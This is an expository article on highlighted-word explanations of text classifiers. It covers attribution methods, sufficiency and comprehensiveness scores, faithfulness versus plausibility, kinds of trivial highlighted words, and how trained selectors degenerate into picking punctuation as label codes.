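# Meaningful and trivial evidence in highlighted explanations of text classifiers

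## What a highlighted word says about a classifier's decision

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Some classifiers handle far more serious material. *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification* (Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro, 2022) mentions systems that look for signs of suicidal thinking in social media posts and for modern slavery. A neural classifier returns a label and a probability but no reason, and inspecting its computations does not supply one. People who build or rely on these systems therefore often attach an explanation. One long-established kind is the highlight, a set of words from the input marked as the ones that mattered to the decision.

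Some highlighted words are much more useful than others. A reader learns something about the decision when "superb" is highlighted in a favourable film review, but learns nothing useful from a highlighted comma, which makes the comma a trivial word.

### Two ways to get a highlight

The more common way to produce a highlight starts from a decision the classifier has already made. An attribution method scores each input word's influence on that decision, and the highest-scoring words become the highlight. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of these methods. Some delete or mask words and record how the output changes, while others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the network's representation of each word. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced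 LIME, which works with any classifier. LIME generates many copies of the text with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model, and a cap on the number of words keeps the explanation short.

The other way builds the selection into the classifier. In a select-predict model, a selector picks words and a predictor decides from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two parts together on ordinary labelled texts, without showing them any words that people had marked. Training minimised this cost:

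cost = prediction error + λ₁ × (number of words picked) + λ₂ × (number of switches between picked and unpicked)

The second term favours short selections and the third favours phrases over scattered words, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting their weights. On beer reviews, the model might select "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the reason for a high appearance rating. About 96% of the words that the best version selected for appearance came from sentences that people had labelled as describing appearance. But no term rewards meaning as such, and a selector can end up picking punctuation.

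When the classifier is a large language model, a user can also ask it which words mattered, but its answers can differ sharply from attribution scores. Brandl and Eberle (2024) compared the two on four open-weight models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. Attribution methods often gave their highest scores to structural items, such as the marker that opens the text. The model needs these items for its internal processing, but they carry no evidence about the label.

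### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "A slow start, but the lead performance is superb" a 0.90 probability of being "positive". Only the word "superb" is highlighted. The probability is 0.88 when the input is just "superb", and 0.35 when the input is the review with "superb" deleted.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, defined a measure for each of these two tests. Let p be the probability of the label that the classifier originally predicted, x the full text and r the highlighted words. Then:

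sufficiency = p(x) − p(r) = 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure drops in the classifier's confidence in its prediction. A good highlight has a small sufficiency score, because the highlighted words alone nearly preserve that confidence, and a large comprehensiveness score, because confidence falls when they are removed. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both scores. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the classifier became more confident after the words that supposedly explained its prediction were removed.

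"Superb" does well on both measures here, but a word can do well on one and poorly on the other. In another invented example, the review is "Superb and never dull" and the classifier gives "positive" a score of 0.92.

| Highlight | Probability with the word alone | Probability without the word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| "never" | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

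"Superb" is the better highlight by sufficiency, but "never" is better by comprehensiveness, since deleting it leaves "Superb and dull". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the two measures can rank the same pair of highlights in opposite order, and they don't treat this as a defect in either measure. A highlight could mean that the decision depends on these words, or that these words are enough to support it. Which measure to use depends on which meaning is intended.

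### Faithfulness and plausibility

Both measures are meant to assess faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Researchers often measure it as overlap with human rationales, the words a person marked as the reason for a label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, since an explanation can have either without the other.

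A highlight that nobody would find plausible can still be faithful if the classifier relied on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it scored 94% on held-out messages. LIME then showed that the words driving its prediction for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. It was a spurious cue, a word that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) reworks the case with a different classifier, and there removing "Posting" lowers the atheism score from 0.58 to 0.43.

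Jacovi and Goldberg describe the opposite case in a thought experiment, where a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and would make better decisions as a result. Yet the highlights would have no connection to how the classifier decided.

A milder version of that gap appears in real measurements. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights, the weights a network places on different words as it combines them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human rationales, attention scored 0.417 and LIME 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. On comprehensiveness, LIME scored higher, with 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. Those were 2019 models, but in general, agreement with people cannot replace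 a test of the classifier. Even words that experts mark need that test. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) assumes that experts' marks are plausible reasons for a cancer diagnosis and measures their faithfulness separately. Readers can't judge faithfulness by eye either, because they would already have to know how the model worked, and then they wouldn't need the explanation.

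Researchers dispute whether to pursue plausibility at all. In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call pursuing it an ethical issue, because the reader wants to understand the decision, whereas an explainer built for plausibility is designed to persuade, even when the decision is wrong. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) disagree in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They train the classifier itself on human rationales and leave the explanation method unchanged, so that the classifier comes to rely more on words people would choose. This seems a fair reply, but it holds only if the explanation method accurately reflects the change, which Resck and colleagues acknowledge they assume.

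### Summary or evidence

The second Jacovi and Goldberg paper covers what a reader takes the marks to mean, which the usual definitions leave out. It lists eight claims that a reader might attribute to marked text. Six are reasonable expectations, which fall into two overlapping readings.

| Claim about the marked text | Summary | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the decision | | ✓ |
| Its selection came after the decision | | ✓ |
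| It is sufficient for the decision | ✓ | ✓ |
| Its selection took no account of the decision | ✓ | |
| Its selection came before the decision | ✓ | |
| It contains all the information behind the decision | ✓ | |
| The pattern of marks alone is enough for the predictor | | |
| It explains nothing | | |

In the example, the highlighted word "superb" can safely be read only as evidence, like two lines that a judge quotes from a case file after reading all of it and ruling. A summary would be like a condensed file that a clerk prepares for the judge before the ruling. Someone who reads the highlight as a summary will conclude that "slow start" played no part in the decision. That conclusion has no basis, because the classifier processed the entire review.

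In a select-predict model, the predictor receives only the words that a selector has chosen, so DeYoung and colleagues treated these models as faithful by construction. This holds for the predictor, but the selector receives the whole text. If its training exposes it to the task, the selector can determine a label itself and then choose whichever words will lead the predictor to the same label. The chosen words may look like a summary of the text, but in that case they are neither a summary nor genuine evidence for the decision.

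### Predict-select-verify

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order of work, which aims only at the evidence reading:

1. **Predict.** The classifier reads the full text and decides. In the invented example it answers "positive", at 0.90.
2. **Select.** A selector proposes some words from the text, here "superb".
3. **Verify.** The same classifier reads the proposed words alone. If it gives the same label, the highlight stands. "Superb" gives "positive" at 0.88 and passes. If "slow start" alone gave "negative", the selector would have to propose something else.

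The third step is not very informative unless the classifier can handle fragments of text. Jacovi and Goldberg used BERT, a language model originally trained to recover masked words, and included randomly highlighted texts when training it for the task. Without such preparation, a lone word may be so unlike the classifier's training data that the output is uninformative. Sun raises the same concern about sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests in general.

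The procedure guarantees that the marked words support the decision, in the sense that the classifier reaches the same label from them alone. It also doesn't reduce accuracy, because the classifier uses the full text to make its decision. By comparison, three select-predict models made between 13% and 22% more errors on IMDB film reviews than similar classifiers that used the full text.

Passing the check does not guarantee that the marked words were all the classifier used. "Superb" would pass whether or not "lead performance" also raised the score. The marked words may also be uninformative. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a long, mixed review of a book holder with only "nice" marked. The word passes the check, but it is a trivial explanation of a positive decision.

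The check is also loose enough that many highlights can pass it for a single decision, so choosing among them requires other criteria. It compares labels, not probabilities, so in a two-label task a highlight would pass even if the label's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.51. Highlighting the entire text always passes. If a classifier leans towards "positive" when it sees almost nothing, highlighting only a comma will also pass for a positive decision.

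### Three uses for a highlight

Those grounds depend on what the reader wants to do. Schlegel and colleagues define usefulness as what an explanation adds to the prediction for someone making a decision, and they distinguish it from plausibility and faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg name three uses against which to judge usefulness.

**Disputing a decision.** A person who objects to an outcome can argue that the classifier wrongly ignored some words, or that the marked words should have led to a different result. Verified evidence works well for the second objection, because it shows that the classifier draws that label from those words. The first is harder to argue, because a highlight that marks only "nice" doesn't show whether the book holder's sturdiness also affected the label. The law sometimes requires more than supporting evidence. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that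 American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state all the principal reasons accurately. Otherwise, a lender could give an innocuous reason that fitted the refusal when the real basis was a protected characteristic.

A developer debugging a classifier wants to know whether it relied on the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part, since the two faults need different repairs. An implausible highlight can be the most useful kind for this purpose. Ribeiro and colleagues learned from the highlighted word "Posting" that the newsgroup data had a serious flaw, which a more convincing highlight would have hidden. Removing the message headers wasn't enough, because the classifier then used the names of prolific posters.

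**Taking advice.** A reader who does not know the right answer may trust the classifier and learn from the text it highlights, or may trust it more or less depending on whether the highlight fits what they already believe. Plausibility has the most influence in this setting, and it can lead readers to trust the classifier too much or too little. The imaginary system that highlights random content words would help its users on average. But Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for that judge.

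## The kinds of trivial word and how to recognise them

A comma can end up in a highlight for several reasons. A language model may depend on punctuation to process the text, a classifier may be so confident that a comma alone preserves its decision, or a trained selector may have learned to pick commas as a signal. The comma looks equally useless in each case, but each fault needs a different repair, so it is more practical to sort trivial words by why the method selected them than by appearance.

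### True but uninformative words

In Jacovi and Goldberg's book-holder example, the highlight is the single word "nice". The reviewer also calls the holder strong, sturdy and big enough for heavy textbooks, but complains that it costs too much for a piece of plastic and that its clamps tend to fall off. "Nice" supports the label "positive" but doesn't show how the classifier weighed the sturdiness against the price and the clamps, which is the only difficult part of the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg compare it with a fuller highlight that summarises the review, and observe that the single word is easier to understand but far less useful.

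One sign of a trivial word is that it nearly repeats the label. "Nice" is close to a synonym for "positive", so the same highlight would fit thousands of other favourable reviews. The rest of the text matters too, because "nice" would be a good explanation if the whole review were "It's nice".

In longer texts, words for the general topic cause a similar problem. Brandl and Eberle asked language models whether news articles contained particular signs of forced labour. For two of the signs, abuse of vulnerability and abusive working conditions, the words that people and models marked most often included "workers" and "work". Those are among the most frequent words in the collection, so they do little to separate one article from another. The marked words were much more specific for excessive overtime, where they included "hours" and "day", and for physical and sexual violence, where they included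 "sexual" and "violence". Comparing the most frequently highlighted words with the most frequent words in the collection is a quick way to find topic words.

A word that is uninformative about one decision can still be informative when explanations of many decisions are examined together. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) collected the words that were enough on their own for each of two neural networks to give a beer review a high aroma rating. "Delicious" and "very nice" appeared for only one network. Since both expressions could equally praise the taste, they concluded that this network was worse at telling praise for the aroma from praise for anything else, which a developer could not have learned from a single review.

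### Spurious cues

A spurious cue can appear in a highlight because the classifier actually uses it. Suppose most of the Business articles in a training set come from Reuters and most of the Sport articles from elsewhere. A classifier can learn to treat "Reuters" as evidence for Business, and an accurate attribution method will then highlight the word.

A highlighted agency name alone doesn't prove the fault, however. Brandl and Eberle found "Reuters", "CNN" and a photographer's credit in attribution highlights of the forced-labour articles, but they had not trained the models on those labels or tested whether the agency names in particular affected the answers.

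A word is more likely to be trivial when both a person who knows the task can't connect it to the label and replacing it with a similar word changes the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was so short. Their imaginary classifier labels the review negative, but switches to positive if "Hawaii" replaces "Iran". The highlight shows only "disappointed", because its selector learned to pick the kinds of words that people mark. A highlight can therefore look reasonable even when the classifier relies on spurious cues.

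Some cues can't appear in a highlight because they aren't words. eli5's *TextExplainer*, a tutorial for a software library that includes LIME, demonstrates this with a contrived classifier that labels a message as medical if it contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. LIME correctly highlighted "medication" but could not mark the length. The problem showed up in LIME's accuracy check, which measures how well its linear model reproduces the classifier's labels. The score was 0.79, compared with 0.99 for an ordinary classifier on the same message.

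The ordinary classifier gave that message, which was about kidney stones, a 0.995 probability of being medical. Its highlighted words included "kidney", "stones", "medication" and "pain", but also "recall" and "tech". Deleting all six reduced the probability to 0.376, so they mattered as a group, but this doesn't show whether "recall" contributed anything. "Tech" came from the phrase "x-ray tech", though it looks like a mistake on its own. Any strange word is worth checking in its original phrase before calling it spurious.

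Even a word that stays strange in context may reflect something real. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studies words that strongly signal a fake review although people can't see why. It uses a language model to propose a pattern of language use behind such a word, then tests whether that pattern also predicts fake reviews in other data. Perhaps people who invent a visit name the city because they have no details to give. If that pattern also predicted fake reviews in other data, "Chicago" would be an unfamiliar clue, and the classifier would be right to use it.

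A spurious cue can be meaningless as a reason for a classification and still be the most useful clue for someone debugging the classifier, as "Posting" was in the newsgroup messages. Software that removes such words to make highlights more readable also removes the evidence that the classifier needs repair.

### Structural tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The input also contains tokens that are not part of the article, such as a start-of-text marker and the task instructions.

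Layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the attribution methods that Brandl and Eberle used, takes the score for the model's answer, traces it backwards through the network, and divides it among the tokens that contributed. The start marker, which the model needs for its processing, often receives a large share. But it is the same in every input, so it can't explain why one article got the answer "yes" and another got "no".

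Brandl and Eberle counted formatting tokens among the top-ranked 5% of tokens from each source. These are the shares for articles on abuse of vulnerability:

| Model | Human rationales | Words the model named | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3% | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen 3 | 3% | 2% | 17% |
| Mistral | 2% | 2% | 32% |

The figures for articles on violence are almost the same. Formatting makes up about 12% of the news collection, so Mistral's attribution highlights contain far more of it than the articles do, while Gemma's contain less. The size of the problem depends on the model. Typical examples of formatting were pieces of web addresses, "Copyright" and the "By" before an author's name.

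Brandl and Eberle tested whether these highlights are faithful, even if unattractive, by masking tokens in order of rank and recording how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. Early on, masking the words that the model itself had named lowered this preference more than masking the tokens that attribution ranked highest. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because they had ordered the named words by testing which ones had the largest effect when masked. In random order, the named words had a weaker effect.

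Structural tokens are easy to recognise because they keep ranking high when the article changes, and many don't appear in the displayed text. The simplest remedy is to remove web addresses and copyright lines from the input, then rank only the tokens of the text being classified. Reporting the excluded tokens' share of the total score would also help, because otherwise a word with 2% of the score could top the list and appear to have determined the classification.

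### Leftover fragments and label codes

Instead of highlighting the top of an attribution ranking, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from the bottom, with a procedure they called input reduction:

1. Estimate each word's importance, which is the fall in the probability of the model's original answer when that word is missing.
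2. Delete the least important word.
3. Estimate the importance of the remaining words again, and continue for as long as the answer stays the same.

The words left after input reduction were often not the important ones. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla. When input reduction cut the question to "did", the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

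Across three tasks, the shortened text averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. Feng and colleagues found that people scored 31.7 out of 100 on the shortened questions about paragraphs, down from 80.6 on the full questions. People preferred these shortened questions to randomly shortened ones only 54% of the time. In these tasks the model still had another input, such as the full paragraph about Tesla, so "did" was not its only evidence. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment classification, where the model receives only the shortened text.

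Their main explanation is overconfidence. Training increases a model's confidence in correct answers on normal text, but does nothing to lower its confidence when the text stops making sense. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos", the only word that identified the team, and the model's confidence barely changed. The importance scores were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" fell from most important to least important when one other word was deleted.

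This is awkward for predict-select-verify. "Did" preserves the answer, so it would pass the verification step.

Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by training the model further, rewarding it for being uncertain about the fragments while it continued to learn from complete examples. The average shortened question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. The Tesla question was now shortened to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened text did not have this benefit, so the improvement depended on using the fragments that had fooled the model.

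#### Sufficient input subsets

Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of words in a similar way, with more readable results. A sufficient input subset is a minimal set of words S that keeps the classifier's score at or above a chosen threshold τ when a neutral filler replaces everything else:

f(x with only S visible) ≥ τ

To find a subset of words that reaches the threshold score τ, the algorithm masks the words one by one, each time choosing the word whose removal lowers the score least. Once it has masked every word, it restores them in reverse order until the score reaches τ. It then hides that subset and searches the rest of the text for another, stopping when the remaining words can no longer reach τ. The method is slow. For a 200-word review, the first pass alone takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 runs of the classifier.

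For high aroma ratings, the subsets included "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful", so a search for the smallest sufficient set can find meaningful words. Unlike input reduction, the method returns no subset if the classifier would reach the same decision on an input made entirely of filler. This excludes the default decisions for which a lone comma would count as sufficient.

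A single review can contain several separate subsets of words that are each enough for the same prediction. Carter and colleagues show one with three such subsets for a favourable aroma rating. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) lists overconfidence and this kind of redundancy as possible reasons why explanations of newer classifiers are unstable. If a reviewer praises a beer five times, one expression of praise is incomplete but reasonable evidence. An overconfident classifier can instead lead to a highlight such as "did", which is not evidence of anything. Showing the highlight to someone who hasn't seen the full text usually distinguishes the two cases, because they can guess the label from "amazing" but not from "did".

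That test is limited because the classifier may rely on different parts of the text than people do, which can make a fragment look wrong to a person. Carter and colleagues also gave the classifier only the sentences that people had marked as describing the aroma, and these often failed to preserve its decision.

#### Later models

The models in both 2018 papers predate BERT and today's large language models. Later work has found related problems, though mostly with different tests. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, trained BERT on nine film reviews. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, but its "negative" predictions relied on frequent words unrelated to sentiment. Words such as "good" and "bad" became prominent only with about ten times as many reviews, when accuracy reached 85%.

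Chen and colleagues found these words by collecting the top ten from each explanation and scoring every word e for each label y:

score(e, y) = p(e, y) × log( p(y given e) / p(y) )

The score is high for words that appear often in the explanations and mostly with one label, but it favours common words. In a set of 10,000 highlighted words, half of them from negative predictions, "the" would score 0.014 if it appeared 600 times, 420 of them with "negative". "Dreadful" would score only 0.003 if it appeared 40 times, always with "negative". Filler words could therefore rank high partly because of the measure. But "good" and "bad" scored high on the same measure after more training, so the change in the model seems real.

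*Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022) applied sufficient input subsets to models for programming tasks and also found that the models made confident decisions without the features that should matter. The number of words needed also depends on what replaces the rest of the text. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) trained BERT to pick out a small sufficient set itself. For one negative film review, "don't" and "off" were among the few words it needed when a mask replaced everything else. When random content replaced the rest, it needed longer phrases such as "wandering off the TV", which are much easier to understand.

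*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) studied larger language models and found that, on average, 65% of the characters in a prompt with worked examples could be removed without changing the content of the output. The figures were 79% and 86% for two models with about 70 billion parameters, and 52% for one with 8 billion. The comparison with classifiers is loose, because these results concern instructions and examples, which are often repetitive, and not the text being classified. Still, they suggest that larger models are no less likely to answer from small fragments of their input.

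#### Label codes

A selector and predictor trained together can also learn to use meaningless words as a code for the label, such as commas for one class and full stops for another.

### Why a stop-word filter is a poor test

Stop words are very common words, such as "the", "of" and "not", that text-processing software often discards. Deleting them from every highlight looks like an easy way to remove trivial words, and counting them an easy way to measure quality.

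The share of stop words is a misleading measure of highlight quality, as Brandl and Eberle's figures show. Among the top-ranked tokens for the forced-labour articles, stop words made up 34% to 39% of those from human rationales and only 12% to 25% of those from attribution. By this measure, the attribution highlights, which include web addresses and copyright notices, would be better than the words people chose. Stop words make up 38% of the whole news collection, so the human rationales contain them at about the normal rate for running text. People tend to mark phrases, which contain small words, and a stop-word filter would reduce "She told me" to "told".

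Some small words also help determine the label. "Not disappointed" is mild praise, but a highlight that leaves out "not" would appear to support the opposite label. Common stop-word lists contain both "don't" and "off", the words that helped BERT recognise the negative film review.

A stop-word filter doesn't remove "nice", "Posting" or "Iran". The kidney-stone classifier in the eli5 tutorial discarded English stop words before it processed any message, but "recall" still appeared among its highlighted words. A filter would remove the fragment "did", but not "dancing", which was all that remained of a full sentence in another of Feng and colleagues' examples. It is more useful to ask why a word is in the highlight, which can't be determined from its frequency in English.

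| Kind | Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but uninformative ("nice") | Many words support the label, and the method picks an obvious one | It nearly repeats the label or the topic | Include the evidence that made the decision difficult |
| Spurious cue ("Posting") | An accidental pattern in the training data | It has no link to the task, and replacing it changes the prediction | Show it to the developer, then repair the data and retrain |
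| Structural token (start marker) | The model's processing depends on it | It ranks high whatever the text | Rank only the text itself, and report the excluded share |
| Leftover fragment ("did") | Overconfidence on incomplete text | People can't guess the label from it | Train for uncertainty on fragments, and check the decision on a blank input |
| Label code (commas) | Selector and predictor train together | Meaningless marks differ by label | Change how the two parts train |

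## How a trained selector comes to pick punctuation and filler

Label codes arise from the way select-predict models are trained. The loss that Lei and colleagues minimise includes a penalty of λ₁ for each word picked and λ₂ for each switch between picked and unpicked words. In the middle of a review, two separate five-word phrases therefore add 10λ₁ + 4λ₂ to the loss, while a single full stop adds λ₁ + 2λ₂. If the predictor can get the label from either, training favours the full stop. Lei and colleagues state that they assume a short selection is interpretable.

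The selector also learns indirectly. It gives each word a probability of being picked, and training samples a few selections, computes the loss for each, and makes those with lower loss more likely. Newer models replace this sampling with a smooth approximation, but the feedback still comes only from the final prediction. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, but the predictor needs sensible selections to become competent, and neither is available at the start of training.

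### How a full stop comes to mean "positive"

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) coined the term "degeneration" in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. In their toy example, the selector picks only the first word of every negative text and only the last word of every positive one. The predictor can be right every time by checking which end the word came from. The highlight is as short as possible and preserves the label, but it doesn't show what makes the text negative or positive.

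Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, define the words that can serve as such a code. A pattern T is trivial if it is independent of the label Y in the original data:

P(Y | T) = P(Y)

Selection can make punctuation predictive. In an invented set of 1,000 reviews, half are positive, and every review contains a full stop and a comma. The presence of a full stop therefore doesn't help predict the label, and P(positive | full stop) is 0.5.

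1. The untrained selector picks almost at random. By chance, it highlights a full stop in 260 positive and 240 negative reviews, and a comma in the others. Among the highlighted full stops, 260 of 500, or 52%, now come from positive reviews.
2. The predictor sees only the highlights, so it learns to lean slightly towards "positive" when it receives a full stop.
3. Full stops now produce a slightly lower cost in positive reviews, and commas in negative ones. The selector adjusts accordingly. It can do so because it reads the whole review, including words such as "superb" that show which kind of review it is.
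4. After many rounds, the selector highlights a full stop in 450 positive reviews and 50 negative ones. A highlighted full stop now means "positive" 90% of the time.

Full stops are still equally common in both kinds of review. Only the highlighted ones have become informative, because the probability now depends on the selector g:

P(positive | full stop highlighted by g) = 0.90, while P(positive | full stop) = 0.50

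By the fourth step, the selector classifies the text and the predictor only decodes the result. This code differs from the spurious cue "Posting", which was already linked to the label in the newsgroup data. A developer could remove "Posting" by cleaning the data, but a code can develop even in clean data.

Liu and colleagues show a real example from a model trained on beer reviews. The reviewer described the beer's look as "murky, semi-opaque honey", and the model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance, but the entire highlight was one full stop. They call the example cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often this failure happens.

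Another experiment tested how easily a predictor learns from meaningless selections. A selector was trained only to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for helping the predictor, so its picks were effectively random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A second predictor, trained on full reviews, reached only about 58% on the same fragments, which suggests that the fragments contained little real sentiment.

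The 58% may be somewhat too low, since that predictor was trained on full reviews and not on fragments. The first predictor also did poorly on new reviews, so much of its 95% was probably memorisation rather than a code that would work elsewhere. Even so, training accuracy guides the selector. If the predictor can memorise nonsense, its training accuracy will be high whatever the selector picks, and training won't push the selector towards better words.

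### Accuracy hides the problem

A selector can also use ordinary words as a code. Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' model on descriptions of how beers look, with strong penalties for long or scattered highlights. The selector tended to pick colour words. In a review praising a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it picked only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these descriptions begin with a colour, and Yu and colleagues infer that the selector was using some colours to stand for "positive" and others for "negative". This code generalised badly, with an accuracy of 76.4%, against 82.3% for a model that read the full text.

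A drop like that would at least warn a developer, but a better selector can remove the warning. In another version, Yu and colleagues had a classifier label the full review first, then gave that label to the selector. These are the results on longer beer reviews, with about 10% of the words highlighted:

| Model | Accuracy | Highlighted words that people had also marked |
|---|---|---|
| Original select-predict model | 82.1% | 86.1% |
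| Selector also receives a predicted label | 87.1% | 68.4% |
| The same, with a check on the unselected words | 86.2% | 85.7% |

The model in the second row almost matched the 87.6% accuracy of a full-text classifier, but its highlights were the worst of the three. Access to the likely label made it easier for the selector to encode that label in its choice of words and punctuation. For a beer that "looks pretty gross", a selector of this kind picked ". looks", "no" and "no".

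Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes more directly by training classifiers, called probes, to guess a select-predict model's decision from information that should be useless. One probe received only the positions of the highlighted words. The other received ten counts, covering punctuation marks, capital letters and length. Jacovi and Goldberg compared Lei and colleagues' model, in which the selector and predictor train together, with FRESH, in which they train separately. The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent.

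| Dataset | Random guess | Positions, Lei | Positions, FRESH | Counts, full text | Counts, Lei | Counts, FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topics) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 | 41.4 | 46.8 | 43.3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 | 51.2 | 57.8 | 52.5 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 57.7 |

The 69.1% for film reviews is striking because the probe had no access to the words. But as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, it doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. Favourable reviews may simply tend to give their verdict at the end, in which case good highlights would be there too. The counts are a fairer test because their baseline uses the same counts from the full text. Highlighting made punctuation more informative about the decision in every case, though often by only one or two points.

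Separate training reduced the leak on these three datasets but did not remove it. On a fourth dataset, Evidence Inference, the position probe scored higher for FRESH (38.9%) than for Lei and colleagues' model (33.5%). Random guessing would score 33.3%.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe another code that would be hard to find by looking at highlights. The selector can pick meaningful words for every class except one, and the predictor can then choose the remaining class whenever the highlight contains none. Highlights for that class will look like filler, while those for the other classes look sensible.

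### Deciding on one word and showing another

The same shift in probabilities occurs in the imaginary review of a film about Iran, where only "disappointed" is highlighted, but here the highlight is a plausible reason for the label instead of a full stop. "Iran" strongly predicts a negative label in this model's training data, but people rarely give it as a reason. "Disappointed" predicts the label less strongly because many favourable reviews contain "not disappointed".

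Suppose that "disappointed" appears in 200 reviews, of which 120 (60%) are negative. Forty of the 200 also mention Iran, and 36 of those (90%) are negative. If the selector highlights "disappointed" only when "Iran" is also present, 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives "disappointed" are negative. The predictor can then predict a negative label from "disappointed" as confidently as it could have from "Iran".

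Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the hidden order of work in such a model has become predict, select, predict. Someone who disputes the outcome will argue about the word "disappointed", even though it had little to do with the outcome. Comparing the highlight with human rationales won't expose the problem, because a person would also have marked "disappointed". The problem is easier to see when the highlight is full of commas.

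### Why BERT made the failure worse

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on beer aroma in which a stronger language model chose worse words. Highlights were scored by F1, which combines the share of highlighted words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the highlight included. The basic select-predict model scored 44.9 out of 100 when built from a three-layer GRU, an older kind of network that reads words in sequence, but only 32.0 when built from BERT, the stronger model.

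Yuan and colleagues count a highlight as a rationalization failure when it meets three conditions:

1. The predictor gives the correct label from the highlight.
2. The overlap with the human rationale is no more than a threshold θ₁.
3. Punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions make up at least a share θ₂ of the highlight.

The second condition is slightly ambiguous. Their text describes the overlap as a share of the highlight, but their formula divides by the number of words that people marked. The failure rates for BERT on the aroma test set were:

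| Overlap limit θ₁ | θ₂ = 0.3 | θ₂ = 0.4 | θ₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 47.71% | 30.74% | 12.40% |
| 0.3 | 69.75% | 44.93% | 17.48% |

The first column probably overstates the problem. Stop words made up a larger share of the human rationales for the forced-labour articles, so a highlight that is 30% stop words may be ordinary, even if it is in the wrong place. The last column is more convincing. In roughly one text in six to eight, BERT reached the correct label from a highlight that missed most of the human rationale and was at least half filler. Yuan and colleagues report that the GRU model failed much less often.

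Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how BERT represents words. BERT turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each of its 12 layers mixes in information from the other words. They measured how much the word vectors in a sentence differ by adding up their variance across all dimensions. The total was far smaller in the last layer than in earlier ones, so the vectors for "caramel" and "the" may be hard to tell apart by then. A selector that works from the last layer can easily pick filler early in training, and a powerful predictor then learns to predict the label from that filler.

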